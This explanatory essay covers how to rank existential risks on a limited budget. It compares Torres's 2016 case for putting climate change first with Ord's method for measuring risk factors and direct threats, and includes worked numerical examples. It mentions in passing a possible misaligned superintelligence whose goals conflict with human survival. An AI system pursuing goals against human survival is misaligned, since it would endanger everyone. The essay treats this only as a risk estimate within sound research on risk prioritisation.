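# Ranking existential risks when resources are limited: context risks and direct threats

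## The question and its basic terms

Asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence could each end human civilisation or damage it beyond repair. Scholars call such dangers existential risks, and the study of them became a field of its own in the early 2000s. Money, trained people and public attention are scarce, so one of the field's practical problems is ranking the risks to decide which to address first.

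A foundation has $10 million and must choose among three proposals. The first would fund a survey that looks for asteroids on a collision course with Earth. The second would fund AI safety, the research that tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. The third would reduce the damage from climate change. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone. Many researchers think a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive field, could do the same if its goals conflicted with human survival. Climate change very probably could not, but countries in a hotter, poorer world might fight more wars and cooperate less, which would make them less able to deflect an asteroid or build advanced AI carefully. Does the third proposal belong on the same list as the other two, and if so, how high should it rank?

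Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, asked roughly this question in a 2016 op-ed for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) and answered that climate change and biodiversity loss should come first. Whether that answer is right depends on some distinctions that are easy to miss.

### What the terms cover

In 2022, the US Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). Most researchers use the term more broadly. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *What is existential security*). This includes extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out.

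Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of catastrophes without extinction: a nuclear war that leaves the survivors at subsistence for good, a totalitarian government whose technology keeps it in power permanently, and extreme climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. The climate case matters for ranking because, on the wider definition usually used in the literature on ranking, a danger can count as existential even if it would never cause extinction.

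A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. The influenza of 1918–19 killed over 3% of the world's population, according to *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. A repeat would be a global catastrophe but almost certainly not an existential one.

Direct threats are hazards that could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. The standard examples are an asteroid impact and a misaligned superintelligence. Torres coined the term "context risk" for a danger that is unlikely to cause extinction itself but shapes the conditions in which humanity faces other risks. Torres's two examples were climate change and biodiversity loss. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) describes both as slow-motion catastrophes whose main effect is to change how dangerous nearly every other existential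 risk is. For instance, a world in environmental chaos might coordinate badly against a pandemic.

Ord's term is "risk factor". *Existential risk factor*, on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), defines a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72*), Ord gave war between great powers as an example of a risk factor and suggested that better education might be a security factor.

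Torres's term "context risk" and Ord's term "risk factor" overlap but are not interchangeable. A context risk is a slow background process, and Torres chose the word "context" for processes that will frame human life for thousands of years. A risk factor is any variable, fast or slow, that changes the total risk when it changes. Climate change fits both descriptions, but a great-power war that breaks out within a week is a risk factor and not a context risk. Calling something a context risk also implies that it is unlikely to destroy humanity directly. Ord's term does not imply this, so something can be both a risk factor and a direct threat. Ord treats climate change as both, because he gives it a small chance of destroying humanity's potential directly and also thinks it makes other catastrophes more likely.

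### The size of a problem and the value of the next dollar

An obvious way to rank context risks and direct threats is by their contribution to total risk, which is how far the overall probability of existential catastrophe would fall if one of them went away. Ord has a method for measuring both risk factors and direct threats this way.

The scale assumes that existential catastrophes are about equally bad, so that only their probabilities differ, as EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains. The argument for this is that permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are so much worse than a flourishing future that the difference between them hardly matters. The entry gives two exceptions. A future full of suffering could be much worse than an empty one. A technology such as AI may also raise both the risk of catastrophe and what humanity could achieve if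 it survives, so a measure that counts only the risk makes the technology look worse than it is.

To decide where to send its $10 million, the foundation needs to know the marginal value of its gift, meaning how much the next unit of money or work would reduce total risk. Even a perfect ranking of the dangers by size would not be enough, because the gift will not eliminate any of them. Ord made the same point to Wiblin and colleagues when he advised people to look at how the world already divides its attention and ask what small change they would like to see.

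The common tool for estimating marginal value has three parts: importance, tractability and neglectedness. EA Forum traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell's research programme, and credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with the quantitative version of late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out that version under slightly different names ("scale" for importance, "solvability" for tractability). Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how few resources the problem already receives, since an extra dollar is a large increase to a small budget and a trivial one to a large budget. Written as ratios, the three multiply together:

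good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, which is why the factors are defined this way. For existential risk, "good done" means percentage points of total risk removed.

The larger of two risks can be the worse place to spend the next dollar. In a hypothetical case, risk A accounts for one percentage point of total existential risk and receives $10 billion a year, while risk B accounts for a tenth of a percentage point and receives $10 million a year. If doubling either budget would remove a tenth of the risk it addresses, the added money would reduce existential risk more per dollar when spent on B.

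| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to total risk | 1 percentage point | 0.1 percentage points |
| Current yearly spending | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Risk removed by doubling the spending | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Average reduction per extra $1 million | 0.00001 points | 0.001 points |

Risk A is ten times larger, but a million dollars does a hundred times more good on Risk B. That advantage shrinks as spending on B grows. If each further doubling of B's budget removes the same share of the original risk, the two risks offer equal value at the margin once spending on B reaches $1 billion a year, by which time about two thirds of B has been eliminated. The conclusion that B is the better place to give therefore depends on current budgets. It also depends on the tractability figure, which was made up for the example. If doubling B's budget removed only a thousandth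 of the risk instead of a tenth, the two would be tied from the start.

The example relies on diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates them with Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends medicine first to the places where malaria is most common and supplies are shortest, so later donations save fewer lives. The article's rule of thumb is that if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. There are exceptions, such as political reform, where a campaign may achieve nothing until it reaches critical mass and then achieve a great deal. In such cases, a modest donation does the least good when the cause is neglected.

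*Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. *Evaluation frameworks* points out that donors care about marginal impact, for which the three factors are only a proxy, and warns against scoring causes on each factor and adding up the scores. Adding is valid for logarithms of the ratios above, which is how 80,000 Hours does it, but not for marks out of ten. Where someone can estimate the effect of an extra dollar directly, that estimate is better than one built from the three factors.

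Two further difficulties especially affect comparisons between context risks and direct threats. The first is that the ranking depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to beat a broad one, and that a motivated person can make a cause look more or less pressing by changing its definition. "Finding large asteroids" is a narrow problem, while "climate change" covers everything from home insulation to research on extreme warming, and the best project within it may be far better than the average. The second difficulty is that some people reduce a risk while pursuing other goals, as when companies that sell solar panels reduce climate damage without thinking about human extinction. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and corrects for it under tractability, since extra deliberate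 work achieves less when others have already tried the promising approaches. That is reasonable, but it moves much of the uncertainty into tractability, which is already the hardest factor to score.

### What a probability means for something that has never happened

There is no record of past human extinctions to count, so the numbers in this field come from three kinds of evidence that vary greatly in quality.

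Some risk estimates are based on frequencies. Astronomers use the historical record and tracking of objects in the sky to put the chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century, according to 80,000 Hours. This figure covers only impacts, and some researchers doubt that an asteroid of that size would cause extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000,000. The gap between the two figures shows how much the risk depends on what happens after an impact.

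Ord also uses humanity's survival as a kind of frequency evidence. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of ending the species in each century, the probability of surviving this long would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk must be below roughly 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument covers even natural hazards that nobody has thought of yet. It assumes that natural risk has not been rising, and it does not apply to dangers that people created recently.

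Researchers use models to estimate the risk from some of those newer dangers. Climate models suggest that a nuclear winter (the cold and dark that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun) is very unlikely to kill everyone. Other models indicate that no amount of carbon dioxide could set off a runaway greenhouse effect that would boil away the oceans. These estimates depend on the models being right, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there is a limit to how much reassurance a single paper in *Nature* can provide.

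That leaves expert judgement, the main basis for estimating the risk from superintelligence. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the century. He explained this figure as about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Both numbers express degrees of belief, something like the odds at which Ord would think a bet fair, rather than frequencies. Splitting the judgement in two makes it easier to argue with but doesn't make it a measurement. A 2017 survey of 350 AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction, at 5%. Those answers record opinion at the time, and the estimates of when such machines would arrive shifted considerably with the wording of the question.

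80,000 Hours also expects a selection effect to raise specialists' estimates, because people who think a risk is large are more likely to study it. The figures can still help rank risks when the gaps between them are large. Ord's estimate for AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids, so he could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without reversing the order. Closer comparisons are much less secure. Context risks are even harder to estimate, because the relevant number is the difference between the chance of catastrophe in the actual world and the chance in an imagined world without climate change, which no one can observe.

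### Whose lives count

Two funders could agree on the probability of every risk and still rank the risks differently. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance this century of killing everyone, and another has a 10% chance of killing a billion people, after which humanity recovers. With a world population of 10 billion, each amounts to 100 million expected deaths. A funder who counts only people alive when disaster strikes would rank the two equally.

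Counting later generations changes the comparison. The astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted by 80,000 Hours, calculated that some 500 trillion people are yet to come, assuming a stable population, lifespans of about 100 years and another 10 million years of human survival. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 5 trillion lives, which makes the extinction risk 50,000 times worse than the other risk. This reasoning underlies the claim in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) that, on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

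Among the foundation's three proposals, a funder who counts only present lives may rank climate work highly for the deaths and hardship it prevents this century, without needing any theory about asteroids or AI. A funder who gives distant generations equal weight will care mostly about whether climate change alters the odds of an existential catastrophe, so the case for climate work will depend almost entirely on its indirect effects.

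Philosophers disagree about which funder is right. Greaves notes that early extinction is naturally seen as enormously bad under totalism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The implications of person-affecting views are less clear. These views tie the badness of an outcome to the particular people it is bad for, and people who never exist may have no complaint. Views that put far more weight on preventing suffering than on adding happiness may not count extinction as bad at all. Greaves thinks that even people who hold these views would probably recognise a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

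*Democratising Risk* objects more generally that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. It argues that researchers should study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of extinction. That seems workable for estimating probabilities, but it is harder to see how it could work for a budget, because the foundation still has to decide how much a loss in the year 3000 matters relative to one in 2030.

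## Torres's 2016 case for putting climate change and biodiversity loss first

By 2016, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all suggested that superintelligence was among the most serious risks to humanity. Torres's op-ed for IEET was about what to do first, and in it Torres allowed that they might be right about the long term. In August 2016, Torres agreed outright in *Agential Risks* that superintelligence is the greatest long-term threat to human survival.

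In a February article for Common Dreams (2016), Torres had made a narrower version of the argument, putting cuts to greenhouse gases ahead of work on nuclear weapons because a changing climate would affect how often conflicts broke out. By summer the argument also covered superintelligence and asteroids, and Torres was calling climate change and biodiversity loss "context risks". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI July, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) listed the op-ed as "Climate Change is the Most Urgent Existential Risk". That title is stronger than the text, in which Torres says that neither problem is likely to cause extinction directly.

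The argument runs like this:

1. Climate change and biodiversity loss will shape the conditions of human life for the rest of this century and for thousands of years afterwards.
2. They make wars and terrorist attacks more likely.
3. Meanwhile, technology is putting more destructive weapons within reach of more people.
4. A society under environmental strain will be worse at building a superintelligence that shares human values, and worse at deflecting an asteroid.
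5. Therefore, climate change and biodiversity loss should take priority over every other known risk, at least in the near term.

On superintelligence, Torres writes that a world of wars and unrest might lose research funding, university programmes that train new scientists, conferences, peer-reviewed journals, and contact between fields such as computer science and ethics. Such a world might also be more prone to an AI arms race, Torres adds, in which somebody builds a hostile superintelligence by mistake or on purpose. Deflecting an asteroid requires someone to design, build and launch a spacecraft, and Torres expects a world preoccupied with its own survival to find that harder.

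### Testing the steps

The claim about duration has the best support. Torres cites a 2016 study by more than twenty scientists, who concluded that the effects of climate change will last longer than civilisation has existed. But a long-lasting problem isn't automatically urgent. If superintelligence arrives within decades, the climate of the year 5000 won't affect how safely people build it. New funding also can't prevent damage that is already irreversible.

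Torres bases the link to conflict on statements by US defence and intelligence officials, research into the Syrian civil war, and a thought experiment. In the *Agential Risks* version, Torres asks whether wars are more likely in a world with megadroughts, heatwaves and rising seas or in a world without them. Most people will pick the first world, and they are probably right, but their answer gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. The thought experiment also compares severe environmental damage with none at all, whereas a foundation with $10 million could, at most, make the damage very slightly less severe.

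More wars would not necessarily increase existential risk, either. Torres argues in *Agential Risks* that states and political terrorists are unlikely to cause extinction deliberately, because they want to survive and to change the world rather than end it. Anyone trying to kill everyone would have to accept dying too, and Torres found no notable apocalyptic group that had combined mass suicide with the aim of killing everyone else. Extra conflict would therefore have to cause extinction by accident, as when a government misjudges how many warheads would bring on a nuclear winter, or through a very unusual attacker. Torres explains how environmental decline might produce more such attackers. Apocalyptic movements tend to form during extreme social stress, and visible ecological damage could push some radical environmentalists towards violence. Both ideas are plausible, but they are much narrower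 than the claim that wars will become more common.

The spread of destructive technology makes any given amount of conflict more dangerous, but the technology would spread in a stable climate too. Its spread is also a reason to consider spending the money instead on keeping the worst weapons away from the people who would use them.

The asteroid half of the fourth premise adds almost nothing to Torres's case, because the risk is so small to begin with. Ord estimates it at 1 in 1,000,000 over the next century. If environmental strain made an asteroid catastrophe ten times as likely, it would add roughly 1 in 100,000 to the risk. If the same strain raised Ord's estimate for AI from 10% to just 10.1%, it would add 1 in 1,000, about a hundred times as much.

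So much depends on how environmental strain affects AI development, and even the direction of that effect is unclear. War and lost funding would slow both the people building advanced AI and those trying to make it safe. If both groups slowed equally, the world might just reach the same danger later. Strain raises the risk if it hurts safety work more than development. An arms race, which Torres covers in one sentence, could easily have that effect, since rival governments would keep funding faster progress while cutting corners on safety.

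A more awkward problem for Torres's case is that funders could probably address these dangers more directly. If a troubled world might stop paying for AI safety research, a foundation can fund it instead, including by endowing university programmes and hosting conferences. An arms race is harder to prevent with money, but talks between the rivals look like a more direct way to prevent one than cutting carbon emissions.

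Even if all four premises are true, the ranking needs numbers that Torres does not supply. Let T be the total existential risk from direct threats in the world as it is, and suppose environmental decline has multiplied that risk by m. Ending the decline altogether would reduce the total by T × (1 − 1/m). A gift that prevents a share s of the decline would buy roughly s times that reduction. If the same gift could instead remove a share d of the risk from AI, which we can call A, then climate work is the better choice when

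s × T × (1 − 1/m) > d × A

This example uses invented values of 10% for T and 5% for A. If environmental decline has raised the total risk by a tenth (m = 1.1), ending the decline would lower that risk by about 0.9 percentage points. Climate work would then be the better use of the gift only if the gift prevented a share of the decline more than five and a half times as large as the share of AI risk it could have removed. If the decline has doubled the total risk (m = 2), ending it would lower the risk by 5 points, and preventing a given share of the decline would reduce the total risk as much as removing the same share of AI risk.

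Torres's premises support the claim that m is greater than 1, but they don't establish its size or address s or d. For a problem as large as climate change, s is likely to be tiny. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, SJ Beard and Torres (2024) explain that many effective altruists favour AI safety partly because it is neglected compared with climate change and nuclear security, and not necessarily because AI is the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

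### A stronger version of the argument

A defender of Torres could reply that this comparison gives too little weight to the number of threats each approach addresses. AI safety research helps with AI, while a calmer, richer world also helps with engineered pathogens, nuclear crises and dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which can't be worked on directly. The benefits add up across these threats, even though the benefit against any one of them may be small.

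Other researchers' ideas support this reply. Beard and Torres describe the philosopher Nick Beckstead's distinction between "targeted" strategies, which address a particular risk, and "broad" ones, which improve civilisation's general course. They also describe how Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas separate a hazard from the vulnerability that makes it deadly. If a supervolcano erupts, for example, the eruption is the hazard, and the vulnerability is that farming fails worldwide when less sunlight gets through. A modest shock could bring down a sufficiently vulnerable civilisation, so removing the best-known hazards one at a time might leave it nearly as exposed as before.

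The argument is stronger if environmental damage has a threshold. The formula above treats every bit of prevented damage as equally valuable, but Torres cites research suggesting that the global ecosystem could collapse suddenly and irreversibly. If it could, the work that keeps the world just short of that point would be worth far more than the average. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the foundation can't use it to estimate what its $10 million would achieve, because nobody knows where the threshold is.

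Cutting emissions is only one way to reduce many risks at once, though. Beckstead's examples of broad work include better education, better science and a better political system. Someone who wants to help against every threat at once should compare emissions cuts with all of these, and with emergency planning and food reserves. The stronger argument justifies putting context risks on the foundation's list. To justify ranking them first, Torres would have to show that protecting the climate and other species is an unusually cheap way to make the world safer in general.

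A threat might also sometimes encourage cooperation. Torres suggests that an approaching asteroid might unite humanity in a fairly peaceful world, but strongly suspects that it would make a world already in turmoil more vulnerable. Torres offers no evidence for this suspicion, and does not consider whether climate change itself could also bring countries together. Countries that learn to cooperate on emissions might find it easier to cooperate on pathogens or AI.

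Climate change would probably unite people less than an asteroid would, because an asteroid has an arrival date and is nobody's fault. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, argues that slow-moving problems keep shifting people's sense of what is normal, so much of the damage goes unnoticed. Controlling these problems also means regulating how people live, which people tend to resist. Still, if climate change produces any extra cooperation, its overall effect on other risks is smaller than its harms alone would suggest.

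### The 19% figure

The value of a better context depends on how much risk there is to reduce. The op-ed has one number for this, a 19% chance of human extinction this century, which Torres takes from an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the results. They handed out the survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008 and asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

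| Cause of death | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
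| Any cause | not asked | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take these numbers "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected that several cognitive biases had affected the rest, including the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so the selection effect that tends to raise specialists' estimates probably applies to them too.

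A more specific weakness for Torres's purposes is that the survey did not list climate change or biodiversity loss. Several respondents wrote in "climate-induced disasters" and ecological or resource crunches as risks they considered significant, but the survey produced no probability for either. It also classified deaths by their direct cause. If drought led to a nuclear war, the deaths would count under war, so a context effect of any size could be hidden in the 4%. The survey therefore does not support ranking climate change first, and its highest figures for a single cause are for nanotechnology weapons and AI.

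Torres used the 19% to claim that the average American is over a thousand times more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a plane crash. The calculation converts 19% per century into 15.5% over an 80-year life and divides it by the lifetime chance of dying in an air or space accident, 1 in 9,737, which gives about 1,500. The survey covered the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, and correcting for that raises the ratio to about 1,600. So the arithmetic is sound enough, but the result depends on the 19%, which is a guess.

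The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Another 2016 piece for IEET used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, from the British government's *Stern Review* on the economics of climate change. Over 80 years that comes to 7.7%, which would cut the plane-crash ratio to about 750. However, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the Stern figure as an upper-bound modelling assumption, so it is not a better measurement. The post's own estimate is about 10%, or a range of 5–19%, based on the Stern figure, the 2008 survey and a Vox article. Because the Vox article also refers to the survey, this estimate counts the survey's guesses twice.

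### How Torres's position changed

Two years later, *Facing disaster* (Torres, 2018) placed environmental decline alongside the other dangers instead of ahead of them. It names three "Great Challenges" that deserve immediate attention: environmental degradation, the spread of extremely destructive technology across society, and algorithms that surpass human intelligence in every field without sharing human values. Torres considers each one sufficient to cause a significant loss of expected value, which is the value of humanity's possible futures weighted by their likelihood. Such a loss need not involve extinction, so this is consistent with what Torres wrote in 2016. But it changes the case for environmental work, because if environmental decline can do lasting damage itself, its importance no longer depends on how it affects threats such as asteroids or AI.

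Torres now publishes as Émile P. Torres. In their chapter, Beard and Torres describe a way of ranking causes that again favours environmental problems. They judge a cause's importance by its significance (how widely the harm spreads across the world and across generations), its urgency (how soon it will happen) and its ineluctability (whether civilisation can avoid having to deal with it). Climate change scores well on all three, while self-replicating nanobots, their contrasting example, look decades away. These criteria replace only the importance part of the usual framework, so a funder still has to weigh tractability and neglectedness when deciding where to spend the next dollar. Ineluctability may also mislead a funder, because a danger scores low on it if humanity can still escape by deciding not to build something, yet helping humanity make that decision could be an excellent use of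 money.

By 2021, Torres had become a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top moral priority. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change is "not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres calls the statement perplexing, though it is close to Torres's own 2016 claim that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The dispute is over whether that justifies ranking climate change lower. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours explains that it looked beyond climate change because scientists expect it to be extremely damaging but unlikely to end civilisation. Torres's 2016 argument is a fair objection to stopping there, because that reasoning leaves out the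 indirect effects.

Torres's later criticism of longtermism also rests on different values from the 2016 argument. In 2016, Torres assumed that the goal was to prevent extinction and argued about the best way to do it. Torres later argued that longtermism makes people indifferent to harms that are serious but not existential, and in 2022 criticised its treatment of climate change in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A funder could accept either argument and reject the other.

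Some people would reverse the order that Torres proposed in 2016 and work on AI first, in the hope that artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability in all areas) will solve climate change. According to the encyclopaedia article *Émile P. Torres*, Torres objects that they treat climate change as a technical problem and ignore its political, social and economic causes.

*Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, which addresses a different Torres essay, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they don't apply to newer versions of longtermism, most prominently Ord's. Ord is harder to criticize on climate change because he already counts its indirect effects.

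## Ord's method for measuring risk factors and direct risks on one scale

Torres's argument needed a figure for how much environmental decline adds to other risks, but Torres never gave one. In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Ord showed how to define such figures so that climate change and asteroids could appear in the same ranking, though estimating them is much harder than defining them.

### The model from public health

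Ord took the idea from the global burden of disease studies, which estimate how much ill health each disease causes worldwide. A death certificate usually gives one underlying cause, such as lung cancer. But several factors, including smoking, may have made that disease more likely, as Our World in Data's *How do researchers estimate the death toll caused by each risk factor* (2023) explains. Health researchers therefore count deaths by disease and also estimate how many would be avoided if nobody smoked.

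Suppose 2,000 people in a town of 10,000 adults smoke, and lung cancer kills 1% of smokers and 0.1% of everyone else. The town can expect 28 deaths, 20 among the smokers and 8 among the rest. If nobody had smoked, it could expect 10. Smoking therefore accounts for 18 of the 28 deaths. Asbestos might account for some of the same 18, since a smoker who worked with asbestos might have lived if they had avoided either one, so the percentages of deaths attributed to different risk factors can add up to more than 100.

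Ord borrowed from public health the question of how much a risk factor raises risk. Researchers can answer it for smoking by following smokers and non-smokers for years and comparing their death rates. No such evidence exists for human extinction, because researchers can't observe many Earths with and without great-power rivalry.

### The formula

Let X be an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and let F be some factor that affects its probability. Then:

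contribution of F = Pr(X, with F at today's level) − Pr(X, with F at its minimum)

The same formula applies to direct threats. For asteroids, the minimum is a century in which none hits the Earth, and the contribution is how much total risk would fall as a result. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this gives "an apples to apples comparison" between risks and risk factors. He thought effective altruists needed one because they tend to treat someone who works on asteroids as a colleague and someone who works on peace between China and America as an outsider. Yet Ord guesses that war between great powers accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk, far more than asteroids do.

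AI, like climate change, can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, but focuses on how today's less capable systems might make other catastrophes more likely. It also counts as a risk factor anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe. The formula covers this too, because a weaker response raises the probability of X.

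Marginal value depends instead on the slope of Pr(X) at today's level of F, or how much total risk falls when F falls a little. The slope can be very different from the contribution. If a kind of environmental damage does no harm until it passes a threshold, and the world is well past that threshold, removing a little of the damage would not reduce risk, even though removing all of it would reduce risk enormously.

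The formula leaves open two choices that can change the answer. The first is what counts as the minimum of F. For great-power war it is obviously no war, but for climate change it could mean no further warming or the climate of 1800, and the second would give a larger contribution. The other choice is whether to consider learning that F is at its minimum or putting it there. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list of doubts about the chapter, quotes a passage in which Ord asks how much risk would disappear if readers *knew* that the great powers would not fight. In the interview, he instead imagines pressing a button that rules war out. Learning that the great powers would stay at peace until 2120 would be evidence that their leaders were unusually careful, and such leaders would probably be careful with AI as well. Some of the fall in risk would be due to the careful leaders,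 and preventing war in some other way wouldn't produce that part, so a funder needs the version with the button.

### Ord's estimates

*The Precipice* gives these chances that each cause will bring about an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
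| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Environmental damage apart from climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

The two pandemic figures differ by a factor of about 300. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that humanity's long survival limits how dangerous natural diseases can be, and that evolution favours germs that spread, so they kill their hosts only to the extent that killing helps them spread. A military laboratory or an apocalyptic cult, however, may be trying to kill as many people as possible. Ord attributes much less of the risk to scientists who make viruses more infectious for research, because their viruses remain fairly close to the wild ones.

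Ord's table has no line for great-power war. Any risk such a war adds is spread over the lines for nuclear war, engineered pandemics, AI and so on, so anyone who ranked causes by their lines in the table would miss it. In his total, Ord allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. If humanity carried on as usual, he would put the total about twice as high.

These figures are one person's judgement from 2020. Ord asks readers not to treat them as objective and says they are meant to "show the right order of magnitude". Each, he says, could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, which reproduces the table, raises the concern that people will anchor on the numbers, shifting their own estimates towards the first figure they see.

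A factor of three seems narrow for guesses like these. Someone who shared Ord's 50% chance of AI surpassing humanity, but put the chance of then losing control at 2% instead of 20%, would get a risk of 1 in 100, a tenth of Ord's estimate. It is hard to say what evidence would show which estimate was right. *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020) argues for significantly lower figures for both AI and pandemics. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a few years after his original estimates, Ord reconsidered four of the largest risks and judged that the risk from climate change had fallen.

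### A worked example

Suppose that the world will spend the next century either calm or under strain, with a 50% chance of each, and that there are only two direct threats, superintelligence and pandemics. Both are worse under strain. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Calm world | Strained world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from superintelligence | 8% | 12% |
| Risk from pandemics | 2% | 4% |
| Risk from either | 9.84% | 15.52% |

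Within each world the two threats are independent, so the chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each. In the calm world that is 0.92 × 0.98, or 90.16%, which leaves a risk of 9.84%. Averaging the two worlds gives a total risk of 12.68%. The contributions come from removing one thing at a time:

| Removed | Risk remaining | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Strain | 9.84% | 2.84 points |
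| Superintelligence | 3.00% | 9.68 points |
| Pandemics | 10.00% | 2.68 points |

These contributions add up to 15.2 points, although there are only 12.68 points of risk to remove. The figures of 22% for strain and 76% for superintelligence therefore can't be read as separate shares of the risk that each one causes.

The two direct threats alone add up to 12.36 points, 0.32 less than the total. That gap is the chance that both would strike, in which case removing only one would save nobody. Adding strain's 2.84 points pushes the sum over the total because all of them work through superintelligence and pandemics, whose contributions already include them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that contributions generally overlap, so once one danger has gone, removing another "won't do what it says on the tin".

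The order of removal therefore matters. Removing strain first reduces total risk by 2.84 points, removing superintelligence next reduces it by 7.84, and removing pandemics eliminates the last 2. Removing superintelligence first reduces the total by 9.68 points, and removing strain afterwards reduces it by only 1 more. The reductions add up to 12.68 points in both sequences.

The ranking can also change. At first, strain contributes slightly more than pandemics, but once superintelligence is safe, pandemics contribute 3 points and strain only 1. In this example, reducing strain helps mostly by making superintelligence less dangerous, so a funder who expects AI safety research to succeed has less reason to fund work on reducing strain.

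For the foundation with $10 million, the relevant changes are small. Lowering the chance of strain by one percentage point, from 50% to 49%, reduces total risk by about 0.057 points. Cutting the risk from superintelligence by 1% of its value, so that 8% becomes 7.92% and 12% becomes 11.88%, reduces it by about 0.097 points. Whether AI safety is the better choice depends on how much of each change the money would buy. If it would buy either that 1% cut or a two-point reduction in the chance of strain, reducing strain does more, lowering total risk by 0.114 points rather than 0.097. If it would lower the chance of strain by only a hundredth of a point, the 1% cut does about 170 times as much good.

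### How risks combine

The example assumes a particular relationship between its two threats. Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, meaning that in a world where one would strike, the other is more likely than average to be one that would strike too. Shared causes such as strain produce this correlation. He recommends checking whether a conclusion holds if the risks are independent, if they overlap as much as possible, and if they never coincide.

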